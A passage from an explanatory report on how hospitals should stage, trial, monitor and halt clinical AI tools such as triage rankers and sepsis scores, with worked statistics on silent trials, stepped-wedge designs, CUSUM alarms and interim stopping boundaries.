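| Wider use | Children, then other hospitals | May later reorder minor cases by itself | Each extension begins with its own silent trial |

The plan limits the number of patients, the number of sites, the severity of the cases and the software's autonomy. A more cautious group would relax only one of these limits at a time, so that it could tell what had caused a new problem. Limiting severity has a drawback, because the group wants the software mainly to spot patients who are in more danger than they appear, and a pilot that excludes patients with life-threatening symptoms will include few of them.

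*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that marks anatomy during keyhole gallbladder surgery, provides a useful principle for setting these limits. The closer the output comes to an irreversible action, the stronger the evidence has to be. Marking the bile duct in a training video therefore requires less evidence than marking it while a surgeon is cutting.

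### Past data and local records

Developers train a model on old records and test it on records not used in training. The test can cover tens of thousands of cases without exposing any patient to the model's output. *Accelerating health system innovation* reports that clinicians at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation help to define the outcome measures before anyone builds the model. The institute measures accuracy, the number of alerts per shift, and the consequences of each false alarm and missed case. Where possible, it repeats the test on more recent patients and on patients from community hospitals. Saini and colleagues want developers to fix the thresholds for continuing or stopping before they tune the model, because otherwise they could choose whichever measure makes the model look best.

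Good results at this stage are weak evidence that a model beats doctors. Genin and Grote (2021) point out in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* that in many such studies, experts judge an image without the patient history they would have in the clinic. The median number of experts per study was only four. One study of past data suggested that AI had an advantage in diagnosing childhood cataracts, but in a later randomised trial the AI was less accurate than senior consultants.

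The hospital then runs the finished model on its own past records. The first Epic sepsis model would probably have failed this test, given its results at Michigan. But local records still differ from live data. A laboratory value may show the time when a nurse took the sample, although the result reached the record an hour later. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models inside a hospital's records, warns that researchers may also exclude patients based on facts that nobody knows at the moment of prediction. For instance, a test of the ranking software might leave out everyone who went home before seeing a doctor, although nobody can identify those patients when the software ranks them.

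### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the system runs on live patient data, but nobody who treats the patients sees its output. In the first half of 2024, for example, London's Great Ormond Street Hospital ran a model that predicts how long children will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the hospital stored the predictions for 1,052 admissions where clinicians could not see them. Because care continues as before, the predictions cannot affect the outcomes that researchers use to check them.

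Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, show how badly a model that performs well on past data can fail on live data. At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, they built a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction that will need surgery. On past data, its AUROC was 0.90. In a silent trial of 523 kidneys in late 2020, the model classified every kidney as obstructed, and its AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance.

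The researchers first suspected differences between the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model raised the AUROC to 0.85. The researchers then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial with 711 kidneys, where the AUROC reached 0.91. The second trial was the fairer test because they had used the first to fix the model.

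If clinicians had relied on the model from the start, the wrong file format could have led to unnecessary invasive tests on infants. During the silent trial, the researchers also found that a prediction took less than a minute and learned from a questionnaire that families did not know how the hospital would use the AI. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds stress tests to this stage, such as running the model on images badly distorted by a metal implant.

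A silent trial cannot show how clinicians will respond to the output or whether patients will benefit. The plan should state in advance what to do if the system flags a patient whom the doctors have missed. A researcher who reads the output during the trial may feel bound to warn the doctors, which could save the patient but would weaken the test.

No single score makes every model ready for live use. The final kidney model found 97% of the obstructed kidneys but flagged 46% of those without an obstruction. Whether that is good enough depends on the alternative, which for these infants is several years of repeated ultrasounds and sometimes painful tests.

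### Supervised use by a few clinicians

Live use begins with a small number of clinicians under close supervision. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) published DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting studies of this stage, in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. They developed its 27 items with 151 experts from 18 countries. It covers systems that support clinicians' decisions, not systems that replace clinicians. It specifies what researchers should report and leaves the study design to them.

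Vasey and colleagues want these studies to test whether the system is useful on a small scale, check whether it is safe, examine how people work with it and prepare for a larger trial. They compare the emphasis on safety with that in the first two phases of drug testing.

Earlier stages can show very little about how people work with a system. Saini and colleagues use the example of software that outlines a glioma, a type of brain tumour, to help surgeons plan an operation. In the live pilot, researchers would measure how long it takes to reach an approved outline, how often clinicians correct or reject the software's version, and how often the surgical plan changes. They would also interview staff or watch them at work. The researchers would move to the next stage only if the software proved safe, workable and acceptable to its users, and its results were stable across sites and patient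 groups.

Fosset and colleagues describe a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on past data but failed in clinics in Thailand. The system rejected images taken in poor lighting, and slow internet connections interrupted the nurses' work. A short supervised trial in one of those clinics would probably have revealed both problems.

The hospital group's pilot would still leave a lot unknown. Ten nurses who have volunteered and received training may catch more errors than their colleagues would. Without a comparison group, the hospital cannot tell whether a shorter wait is due to the software. The pilot is also much too small to rule out rare harm.

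### How much a clean pilot can rule out

Suppose the software ranks 250 patients without a serious error. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no error in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

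p ≈ 3/n.

For 250 clean cases, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, the software would make 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 uses. To rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000, the group would need about 30,000 clean cases. A single error among them would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases.

A department that sees 200 people a day would reach 30,000 in 150 days, but someone would have to check every case for errors. Often only some patients count towards the 30,000. If the feared error is ranking a true emergency as minor, only true emergencies count. If these make up 2% of visits, the group would need 1.5 million visits to include 30,000 of them, which would take its six departments more than three years.

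Small subgroups can be misleading for the same reason. In the second silent trial, the kidney model found every obstructed kidney among the girls, and Kwong and colleagues give the range of uncertainty around this result as 100% to 100%. But the data included only six observations of obstructed kidneys in girls. A model that missed 39% of such kidneys would still have about a 5% chance of getting all six right. (With so few cases the 3/n rule is too rough, so this figure comes from the full formula.)

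The bound applies only to patients and working conditions like those in the test. It also does not show whether the software is safer than usual care, since nurses make serious errors too. Even a large pilot will not be enough to assess the rarest harms. According to the gallbladder review, major bile duct injuries are so rare that a firm conclusion about benefit will probably require comparisons across many hospitals and long-term monitoring. Studies of rare events in otherwise healthy people can also require huge numbers of participants. Investigators had to enrol more than 400,000 people to test whether a smartwatch could identify atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. This example comes from *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, an October 2025 report by Angus, Khera and colleagues on a summit that the medical journal JAMA convened.

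### A controlled comparison across sites

To find out whether patients do better, the group has to compare care with the software to care without it. Assigning individual patients by chance would work badly here, because they share a queue, and nurses may judge the next patient differently after working with the software. The group can randomise whole departments instead. In a stepped-wedge trial, every department eventually gets the software, but they start one after another in random order. Here, two start each quarter:

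| Departments, drawn by lot | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | Usual triage | **Software** | **Software** | **Software** |
| 1 and 6 | Usual triage | Usual triage | **Software** | **Software** |
| 3 and 4 | Usual triage | Usual triage | Usual triage | **Software** |

Suppose the software has no effect, but the group hires more doctors over the year, so the sickest patients in every department wait 30 minutes in the first quarter, then 28, 26 and 24. If researchers average the cells of the table, the wait is 28.7 minutes with usual triage and 25.3 minutes with the software. The software seems to save more than three minutes only because most of its use came later in the year, when waits were shorter. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing departments within the same quarter, which gives a difference of zero. Only the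 two middle quarters allow this comparison, since no department has the software in the first quarter and every department has it in the last.

The order has to be random because managers would otherwise tend to start with the best-prepared departments. If one of these has just appointed an energetic new director, its waits may fall faster than elsewhere even without the software, but the software would appear to be the cause. Drawing lots makes such a department no more likely to start early than late. With only six departments, an unlucky draw can still distort the result, so a trial with more sites is more reliable.

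The design has other weaknesses. Nurses who work in two departments may carry habits from one to the other. If the vendor updates the software in July, researchers will struggle to separate the effect of the new version from that of the season. The group also needs to be willing to abandon the schedule if the first departments do badly.

Random assignment does not remove every bias, and Genin and Grote focus on bias from differences between clinicians. If researchers randomly give AI to three of six doctors, and three of the six are senior, there is a one in ten chance that all the senior doctors end up in the same group. This can distort the results because the effect of AI can depend on experience. In a dermatology study that Genin and Grote cite, less experienced clinicians benefited significantly from AI and experienced ones only marginally. The AI made experienced clinicians' results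 worse when they had been confident in their own diagnosis. A trial with mostly junior doctors would therefore exaggerate the benefit.

Doctors working without AI may also try harder because they want to beat it. Researchers call this the John Henry effect, after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill. One colonoscopy trial used a sham AI so that doctors would not know whether they had the real one.

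### Should randomised trials come before wide use?

Genin and Grote largely take for granted that an unbiased estimate of a treatment's average effect requires randomisation and a control group. When they wrote, only seven randomised trials of AI-assisted treatment in real clinics had been completed, according to a published count. Six took place in just four Chinese hospitals, and five involved between four and eight clinicians each. The control dilemma adds a practical reason to demand trials early, since a hospital that already depends on a system will find it harder to act on a bad result.

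Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, argue that researchers have an ethical duty to design field experiments to produce as much scientific benefit as possible, because these experiments directly affect the people who take part. They also think that rewarding deployment without rigorous evaluation encourages researchers to "toss ML models over the fence".

Angus and colleagues consider it "quite impractical" to rely on randomised trials by default, at least as researchers now run them. Such trials are slow and expensive, and they usually test one or two interventions in one setting. A single AI tool might need several trials to cover all its reasonable uses, and evaluating it can cost more than developing it. Fosset and colleagues add that medicine, as well as the software, can change during a trial. In 2016, international guidelines adopted a new definition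 of sepsis, which would have changed the outcome being measured in a trial under way at the time.

Angus and colleagues see more promise in trials embedded in the electronic patient record, which can use data that the hospital already collects. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes a randomised trial of this kind, which tested AI scribes in routine care. Researchers can also run a platform trial, adding and dropping treatments under one continuing protocol. Fosset and colleagues suggest adding each new version of a model to such a trial as a new treatment and dropping old versions. Insurers and many other companies already run quick randomised comparisons of their digital tools, but hospitals rarely do.

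The two camps are closer than they appear, because Angus and colleagues object to slow conventional trials, not to randomisation. The argument that software changes too fast for such trials is also weaker for some products. Many hospitals still used the first Epic sepsis model seven years after its release, so the results of a two-year trial begun in 2018 would have been useful for most of that time. The argument is much more convincing for a chatbot whose maker replaces the underlying model every few months.

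Embedded trials require data systems and statisticians that many hospitals lack. Angus and colleagues quote Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, who said he did not believe that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical care. They propose a national network of health systems that share near-real-time data, which would need federal support. Until a network like this exists, rejecting conventional trials as too slow may often mean running no trial at all.

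It seems reasonable to require a randomised comparison before wide use of software whose errors could delay or change the treatment of seriously ill people, and to let low-risk software take the shorter route that Fosset and colleagues propose. But someone has to decide which software is low-risk, and a program's purpose is a poor guide to its risk. Angus and colleagues note that a program for scheduling operating rooms could greatly affect who gets urgent surgery in time.

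The stepped-wedge design makes it easier to choose between introducing software and testing it first, because the roll-out is itself the trial. A group that needs a year to install software in six departments loses little by choosing the order at random. It would lose more by waiting for a separate trial to finish, and so would its patients if the software turned out to save lives.

### What a staged introduction can miss

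Hospitals that volunteer for pilots tend to have data scientists, enthusiastic clinicians and good computer systems. Angus and colleagues warn that the institutions best able to introduce and assess AI may not represent many others well. A ranking system might pass every stage at a university hospital and fail at a rural one where a single nurse covers the night. The comparison should therefore include ordinary hospitals, although the extra staff and money they need to take part will make them less typical.

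When a model is updated, the hospital has to decide how many stages to repeat. Saini and colleagues propose returning each major update to an appropriate earlier stage. In an example from Fosset and colleagues, a minor adjustment to a sepsis model goes through a seven-day silent test. If a hospital runs the model on 200 patients a day and 4% of them have sepsis, the test will include about 56 cases. That is enough to discover a broken data connection, but even if the new version caught all 56, it might still miss about 5% of cases in the long run.

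Some effects appear only at scale, such as insurers' reactions to AI scribes. If every hospital in a city used the same ranking software, a flaw would affect all of them at once, and an ambulance could no longer avoid it by going elsewhere. A trial in six departments would not reveal this, even if each followed the plan perfectly.

Some effects, such as a loss of skill, can take longer to develop than a pilot lasts. The group could keep one department on usual triage for several years and compare its nurses' skills with those of nurses who use the software. But if the trial shows that the software gets the sickest patients to a doctor sooner, the group will find it hard to justify withholding it from that department's patients.

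## What can monitoring after deployment detect, and what does it miss?

Even a careful trial shows how a system performs only during the trial. Two years later, the hospital may have new scanners, older patients and nurses who have stopped reading the alerts. Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or in how well it performs, and it can begin without anyone noticing. Post-deployment monitoring is the repeated measurement of a system's performance and effects after it enters use. Some of these measurements take almost no effort, but they reveal little about whether patients are better off.

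### What a hospital can measure

The table uses a sepsis score as its example and runs roughly from the easiest measurement to the hardest.

| Measurement | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of patients with a blood count in the first hour | Errors on data that look normal |
| Outputs | Alerts per 100 patients | Whether the alerts are right |
| Overrides | Share of alerts that nurses dismiss | Mistakes that nurses accept |
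| Accuracy | Share of alerts that concern a patient with sepsis | Deterioration that treatment prevented |
| Patient outcomes | Deaths from sepsis | Whether the score caused a change |
| Differences between groups | Missed cases by age, sex or language | Problems in groups with few patients |
| Staff and costs | Time per alert, nurses' skill without the score, spending | Slow changes and effects outside the hospital |

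Checks on inputs and outputs mostly detect technical faults. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms built by its own staff, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The clinic introduced the first in 2019 but began monitoring in earnest only in spring 2024. A weekly email now lists how often each algorithm ran, and for two of them the number fell to zero. One, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, had stopped receiving scans because the text label used to route them had changed. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, stopped receiving scans after a change to the clinic's computer systems, and the clinic retired it because a similar model was already in use. An accuracy test would have missed both faults because there was no output to test.

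The team also gets an alert when a new scanner model appears or when a value falls outside the range seen before. This alert is only a reason to look more closely, because a new scanner may not affect the results.

Even counting how often doctors use an algorithm is difficult. The number of runs overstates use, because the software processes many scans whose results nobody opens. For four of the algorithms, radiologists can click to accept a result, reject it or send it for correction, but counting clicks misses the times they read and use a result without clicking. One week, clicks for an algorithm that measures body composition were far above normal because a new user was clicking on its results by mistake while looking for those of a different algorithm. A click can put the result into the patient's record, so the team improved its training materials.

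Override rates are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If nurses dismiss only 3% of a system's suggestions, the system may be very good, or the nurses may be accepting whatever it suggests. A hospital can find out by checking a random sample of the accepted suggestions. At Mayo, specialists correct the outlines that some algorithms draw. The clinic keeps the corrected versions for three of these algorithms, so it can measure their errors from routine work.

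That by-product disappears when no human checks the output. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers software that would report normal X-rays in the United Kingdom without a radiologist. Hospitals could then no longer run their usual audits of discrepancies between readers, so the article suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the X-rays the AI called normal. Suppose the AI clears 20,000 X-rays a year and radiologists re-read 1,000 of them without finding a serious miss. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as 0.3%, or 60 a year.

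An average error rate can also hide a failure that affects one group. If 5% of patients do not speak the local language and the error rate for them triples from 2% to 6%, the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.2%. Hospitals often cannot rely on earlier research to reveal such differences. Lunde reports that studies of AI devices included few subgroup analyses and frequently left out vulnerable people.

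### How many errors before an alarm?

Once a hospital knows the correct diagnoses, it can count errors, but it still has to distinguish a real change from bad luck. Suppose a radiology department accepts an error rate of 2% from its image reader and learns the correct diagnosis for 100 scans a month. It expects two errors a month, but luck alone would produce four or more in about one month out of seven.

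The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, handles this by adding up evidence from one case to the next. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. After each case, the department updates a score S:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + W)

W is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the latest result fits a raised error rate than the accepted one. If the department wants to detect a doubling from 2% to 4%, then

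W = ln(0.04/0.02) ≈ 0.69 after an error

W = ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ −0.021 after a correct result.

Each error raises the score by about 0.69 and each correct result lowers it by about 0.021, so it takes about 34 correct results in a row to cancel one error. At an error rate of 2%, there is one error in every 50 cases on average, and the score keeps returning to zero. It cannot fall below zero, which stops a long run of good results from building up credit that could hide a later decline. At 4%, there is one error in every 25 cases on average, and each set of 25 adds about 0.69 − 24 × 0.021, or 0.2. At that pace the score would reach an alarm level of 4 after roughly 500 cases, but the true average is nearer 400 because the floor at zero cancels some of the downward steps. Six errors in a row would set off the alarm immediately.

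A higher alarm level produces fewer false alarms but delays the true ones. The approximate averages for this example are:

| Alarm level | Cases until an alarm if the error rate is 4% | Cases between false alarms if it is still 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 290 | 3,300 |
| 4 | 410 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 540 | 28,000 |

An alarm is a reason to investigate, and whether it should also stop the use of the system is a separate decision.

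How much harm occurs before the alarm depends on what share of diagnoses the department confirms. If it confirms every diagnosis, 500 cases at the doubled rate include 20 errors, ten more than it had accepted. If it confirms only one in 20, it needs 10,000 scans to collect 500 confirmed cases, and those scans include 400 errors, 200 more than it had accepted. The confirmed cases may also be unrepresentative. Radiologists check the scans on which the software has marked a fracture, so they discover most false alarms. But a patient whose fracture both the software and the radiologist missed may go to another hospital when the pain gets worse, and the first department never hears about it.

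*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that current monitoring methods often depend on confirmed diagnoses and are frequently manual and improvised. Research offers hospitals little help in choosing better ones. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found that a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. It found one guideline, which contained little on measures or statistical methods. Most sources used familiar measures such as the AUROC with little justification. The open questions listed in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* include which measures should trigger action and how to check accuracy when confirmed diagnoses are late or scarce.

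### A working system can look broken

A warning that a patient will deteriorate may lead to treatment that prevents the deterioration, whereas software's reading of an X-ray doesn't change whether the bone was broken when the image was taken.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients and correctly gives each a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment. Nurses respond to the alerts, and treatment saves 20 of the 40 patients who would have deteriorated. In the records, 20% of the flagged patients deteriorated, so the model seems to have predicted twice the true risk. It also seems to miss a larger share of cases than it does. If another 20 patients deteriorate without an alert, the model has identified 40 of the 60 patients who were in danger, or 67%, but in the records it identified 20 of 40, or 50%.

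The model appears less accurate when staff respond well, because a correct alert looks like a false alarm if treatment prevents the patient from deteriorating. If the treatment were useless, 40 flagged patients would deteriorate and the model would appear perfectly accurate.

If a hospital retrained the model on these records to correct its apparent error, the model would predict a 20% risk for such patients, even though their risk without treatment is still 40%. If nurses receive alerts only for risks above 30%, they would no longer get one for these patients. Without the treatment that the alert used to prompt, 40 of every 100 such patients would once again deteriorate.

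The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and she dies because doctors withdraw treatment in response, the prediction will count as correct.

A fall from 40% to 20% could mean that treatment works, that this year's patients are less ill or that the model has become worse. The hospital cannot tell which from its records alone, and it would respond very differently to each.

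### Separating the prediction from the treatment

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) warn in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that the simple remedy of judging the model only on untreated patients can cause false alarms. Untreated patients are disproportionately those the model rated as low risk, and both the model and clinicians' trust in it change over time. Feng and colleagues developed a version of the CUSUM chart for this situation, with an alarm level that changes as data come in. They used it to check whether a calculator's predicted risks of nausea and vomiting after surgery had become less accurate during the COVID-19 pandemic.

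In simulations, one study found benefits in combining monitoring with updates to the model. It also examined how too much trust in a model may delay the discovery that it has become worse. In the extreme case, doctors treat every patient the model flags, so there are no untreated patients with a high predicted risk to show whether the predictions were right.

Comparing patients with the same predicted risk helps, but doctors also act on things that the record does not contain. If a model flags 100 patients with a predicted risk of 40%, doctors might treat the 60 who look ill and leave the 40 who look well. If only six of those 40 deteriorate, the observed rate is 15%, but the model may still have been right about the whole group. Statistical methods can correct for this only if the record contains whatever led the doctors to treat some patients and not others.

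Holding back some alerts at random avoids the problem, because doctors don't choose which patients go without one. The outcomes of these patients show how accurate the predictions are when no alert prompts treatment. Comparing them with the outcomes of flagged patients whose alerts were sent also measures how much the alerts help, which ordinary monitoring cannot do.

Withholding alerts would harm some of the patients in the withheld group. To measure a 40% risk to within about ten percentage points, a hospital would have to withhold about 90 alerts. In the example, 36 of those patients would deteriorate, and an alert would have saved 18 of them. Doctors might still notice some of these patients without an alert, which would reduce the harm but also make the measurement less accurate.

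Withholding alerts is therefore easiest to justify at the start, when nobody knows whether they help. A stepped-wedge trial already provides such a comparison while some departments wait for the software. Monitoring would require withholding alerts from a new group of patients every year, long after the hospital had good evidence that the alerts save lives. The hospital could withhold only alerts just above the threshold, where patients probably have less to lose, but it would then learn nothing about those at the highest risk. An ethics committee may well regard the practice as research, since its purpose is to learn from patients randomly put at a disadvantage.

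A less harmful alternative is for clinicians to review the records of a sample of flagged patients and judge whether each was in danger when the alert appeared. This takes staff time, and a reviewer who knows that a patient recovered may underestimate how ill she was. For a sepsis score that has already proved useful, reviewing records is still easier to defend than withholding alerts every year.

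### What hospitals do in practice

In 2024, 79% of US hospitals that used predictive AI reported evaluating or monitoring at least some of their models after introducing them, and 58% reported doing so for all or most of them, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Another 18% did not know, which is striking because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer.

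The survey did not distinguish between a single check a month after launch and a chart that someone reads every week. About half of the hospitals responded, and Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences between respondents and non-respondents. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) used the same survey data and judged the hospitals' evaluation of their models to be limited. They also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1% in 2023 to almost 17% in 2024. Those hospitals will struggle to find out when a model's code has changed.

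Surveys from 2026 provide less evidence than their headlines suggest. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that 92% of health systems evaluate AI tools from outside companies before using them, but only 44% have a dedicated testing platform. The survey covered just over two dozen leaders, who did not agree on how to measure an AI tool's success. UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, also promotes its own testing platform on the same page.

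*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports a much bleaker result. It describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in which nearly all projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. The short article does not name the review, so readers cannot check how the studies were chosen or what counted as formal oversight. Its title also overstates the finding. A journal article about building and testing a model may not cover the years after launch, and a hospital may have oversight arrangements that no article describes.

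*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes how UW Health, a hospital group in Wisconsin, gives each AI application its own committee, with members such as doctors, nurses and data scientists. The committee keeps meeting after launch, at intervals that suit the application, and tracks accuracy, the number of alarms, health outcomes and whether the predicted risks still match what happens. By 2022, UW Health had introduced ten models or new versions and retired two.

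One of the retired models predicted crowded days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. The model still worked, but patient numbers had risen so much that the department had increased its daily staffing and no longer needed the prediction. An accuracy chart would not have shown that the model had stopped being useful. Liao and colleagues admit that their committees may not know about AI built into a larger product if the seller does not advertise it as an algorithm.

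The survey and the review can both be right. A data team's yearly check of one model's AUROC counts as monitoring in the survey, but it gives nurses no way to report that alerts arrive too late to be useful.

### Why incident reports are not enough

Staff reports can reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure. At Mayo, users who find an error send a ticket to the technical team, which looks for the cause and tells them when it has fixed the problem. Reports to national systems rarely lead to such a direct response.

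The FDA collects reports on medical devices in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA warns that the reports can be incomplete, inaccurate or unverified, and that they can't be used to calculate how often a problem occurs. If one sepsis score has ten reports and another has two, the first may be more dangerous, or it may be used in five times as many hospitals.

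AI makes these weaknesses worse. A nurse sees when an infusion pump stops, but when a sepsis score fails to raise an alert, the patient's later deterioration looks like the normal course of the disease. These reporting duties also don't cover software that the FDA does not regulate as a device. According to the article on chest X-rays, reports are an insufficient safeguard because people report so few problems with medical devices in general. The article still recommends local and national systems that could reveal patterns in the AI's errors.

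The public database has also been incomplete. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, point out that an FDA programme called Alternative Summary Reporting kept many adverse events out of public view until 2019. They think this has left some health care providers uneasy about relying on the agency.

In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such a network can also collect reports about software that the FDA does not regulate, but it will still depend on someone noticing that the AI was wrong and taking the time to report it.

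### Monitoring in a small hospital

Hospitals with the fewest staff monitor the least. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 62% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after launch, compared with 38% of independent hospitals. The share was 47% among critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote. These figures include only hospitals that use predictive AI, so slower adoption alone does not explain the differences.

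A lack of money and expertise explains part of the gap. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) found that published frameworks for governing AI mostly suit large university hospitals with specialists in data science, statistics and computer systems. It proposes five levels of governance so that each hospital can choose a target that suits its resources. Large organisations are short of resources too. In a survey reported in Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*, 18% of health systems had mature AI programmes, and only half of those had enough resources to introduce AI tools.

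But a small hospital also has too few patients to detect a change quickly, even if it hires a statistician. If it confirms ten diagnoses a month, a CUSUM chart with an alarm level of 4 would take more than three years to detect a doubling of the error rate from 2% to 4%. Fifty such hospitals pooling their results would detect it in less than a month if the rate had doubled at all of them. If it had doubled at only one, the pooled rate would rise from 2% to 2.04%, which is too small a change to notice.

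Coleman and Pencina propose a registry that would pool results and compare hospitals that use the same device. Each hospital would keep its patient records and share only anonymous summaries. They would limit the extra monitoring to devices that can give different outputs for the same input and could cause meaningful harm. This keeps costs down, but it leaves out models that give consistent outputs, which can also become less accurate when the patients change. For some devices, they would repeat the maker's original tests at increasingly long intervals. This is cheap and shows whether the software has changed, but it cannot detect changes in a hospital's patients because it reuses the same data.

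Radiology already has some shared infrastructure for monitoring. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology programme that helps hospitals track how algorithms perform in real use.

The American Hospital Association wants the companies that sell AI to do more of the monitoring. In December 2025, it urged the FDA to pursue risk-based standards for how vendors measure and evaluate their devices after deployment, and to address the barriers that hospitals face. The proposal has merit because a vendor can see results from many hospitals at once, though it would also save the association's members money. But a vendor has little commercial reason to look for failures in its own product. Small hospitals would still have to supply the diagnoses and outcomes, and someone would have to pay for that work.

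## When should a deployment be halted, and who can halt it?

If monitoring shows that a hospital's sepsis score has probably become worse, someone still has to decide whether to switch it off. A halting rule settles part of that decision in advance by specifying a condition under which the hospital will pause or stop using a system. Drug researchers have used such rules for decades, and much of their method also applies to medical AI.

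### How clinical trials stop early

Many large drug trials have an independent data monitoring committee, a group of doctors and statisticians who do not run the trial but see its results while it is under way. The committee may recommend stopping because the treatment clearly works, because it does more harm than good, or because the trial is unlikely to show a benefit even if it continues, which statisticians call futility (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023, *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*).

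Clinical trials have been stopped early for benefit, futility and harm. A Brazilian trial of mechanically removing blood clots after a stroke planned to include 690 patients, but the investigators stopped enrolling when results for the first 174 passed the boundary for benefit. The SHINE trial, which tested intensive control of blood sugar after a stroke, stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. By then, 20.5% of the intensively treated patients had a good outcome, compared with 21.6% of the others. The EARLY trial of an Alzheimer's drug stopped after enrolling 557 of a planned 1,650 participants because of signs of serious liver damage. Its researchers withdrew the drug at once but followed the participants for another six months to look for lasting harm. A hospital that switches off an AI system should likewise keep following the patients the system has already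 affected.

Hospitals probably neglect futility more than any other reason to halt a deployment. If software that ranks emergency patients harms nobody but doesn't get them to a doctor any sooner, no incident will force a decision about halting it, and nurses may go on checking its rankings for years.

The committee keeps the interim results to itself. Pocock (1978) warned in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* that investigators who repeatedly see such results may react to them. Nurses who hear after two months that the ranking software is doing badly may start to ignore it, and then nobody will find out what it could have achieved.

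### Why the boundaries come first

A difference is significant at the 5% level if a useless treatment would produce one at least that large in only 5% of trials. That figure assumes a single look at the data. Pocock calculated that the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% with five looks, each at the 5% level, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. (Five looks at separate patients would give 23%, but here each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to agree.) A manager who checks a dashboard every week looks at the data more than fifty times a year.

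The hospital has to decide in advance how many times it will check the results and which results would halt the deployment. Otherwise, people can always wait for the next result or stop at the first bad one, depending on whether they like the software.

Pocock's solution for five looks is to require significance at the 1.58% level each time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary in 1979 that is very strict at first and then relaxes. It applies to z, the observed difference divided by its standard error. At look k of five, the trial stops if z reaches

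2.04 × √(5/k).

Suppose a hospital network compares care with and without a sepsis score in up to 5,000 patients per group, and about 8% of patients die.

| Look | Patients per group | O'Brien-Fleming boundary for z | Equivalent significance level | Extra deaths that would stop the trial if every look used the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 24 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 3.23 | 0.13% | 34 |
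| 3 | 3,000 | 2.63 | 0.84% | 41 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 48 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 2.04 | 4.1% | 53 |

The formula in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* implies that the O'Brien-Fleming boundary is a fixed total difference between the groups. In this example, the trial stops at any analysis where one group has had about 55 more deaths than the other.

Such caution makes sense before declaring a benefit, because a mistake would spread a useless system to many more patients. It is much harder to defend before declaring harm. Few people would want a committee to carry on after 50 extra deaths among patients with the score. A committee can set a lower boundary for harm than for benefit and accept that it will sometimes stop a harmless system.

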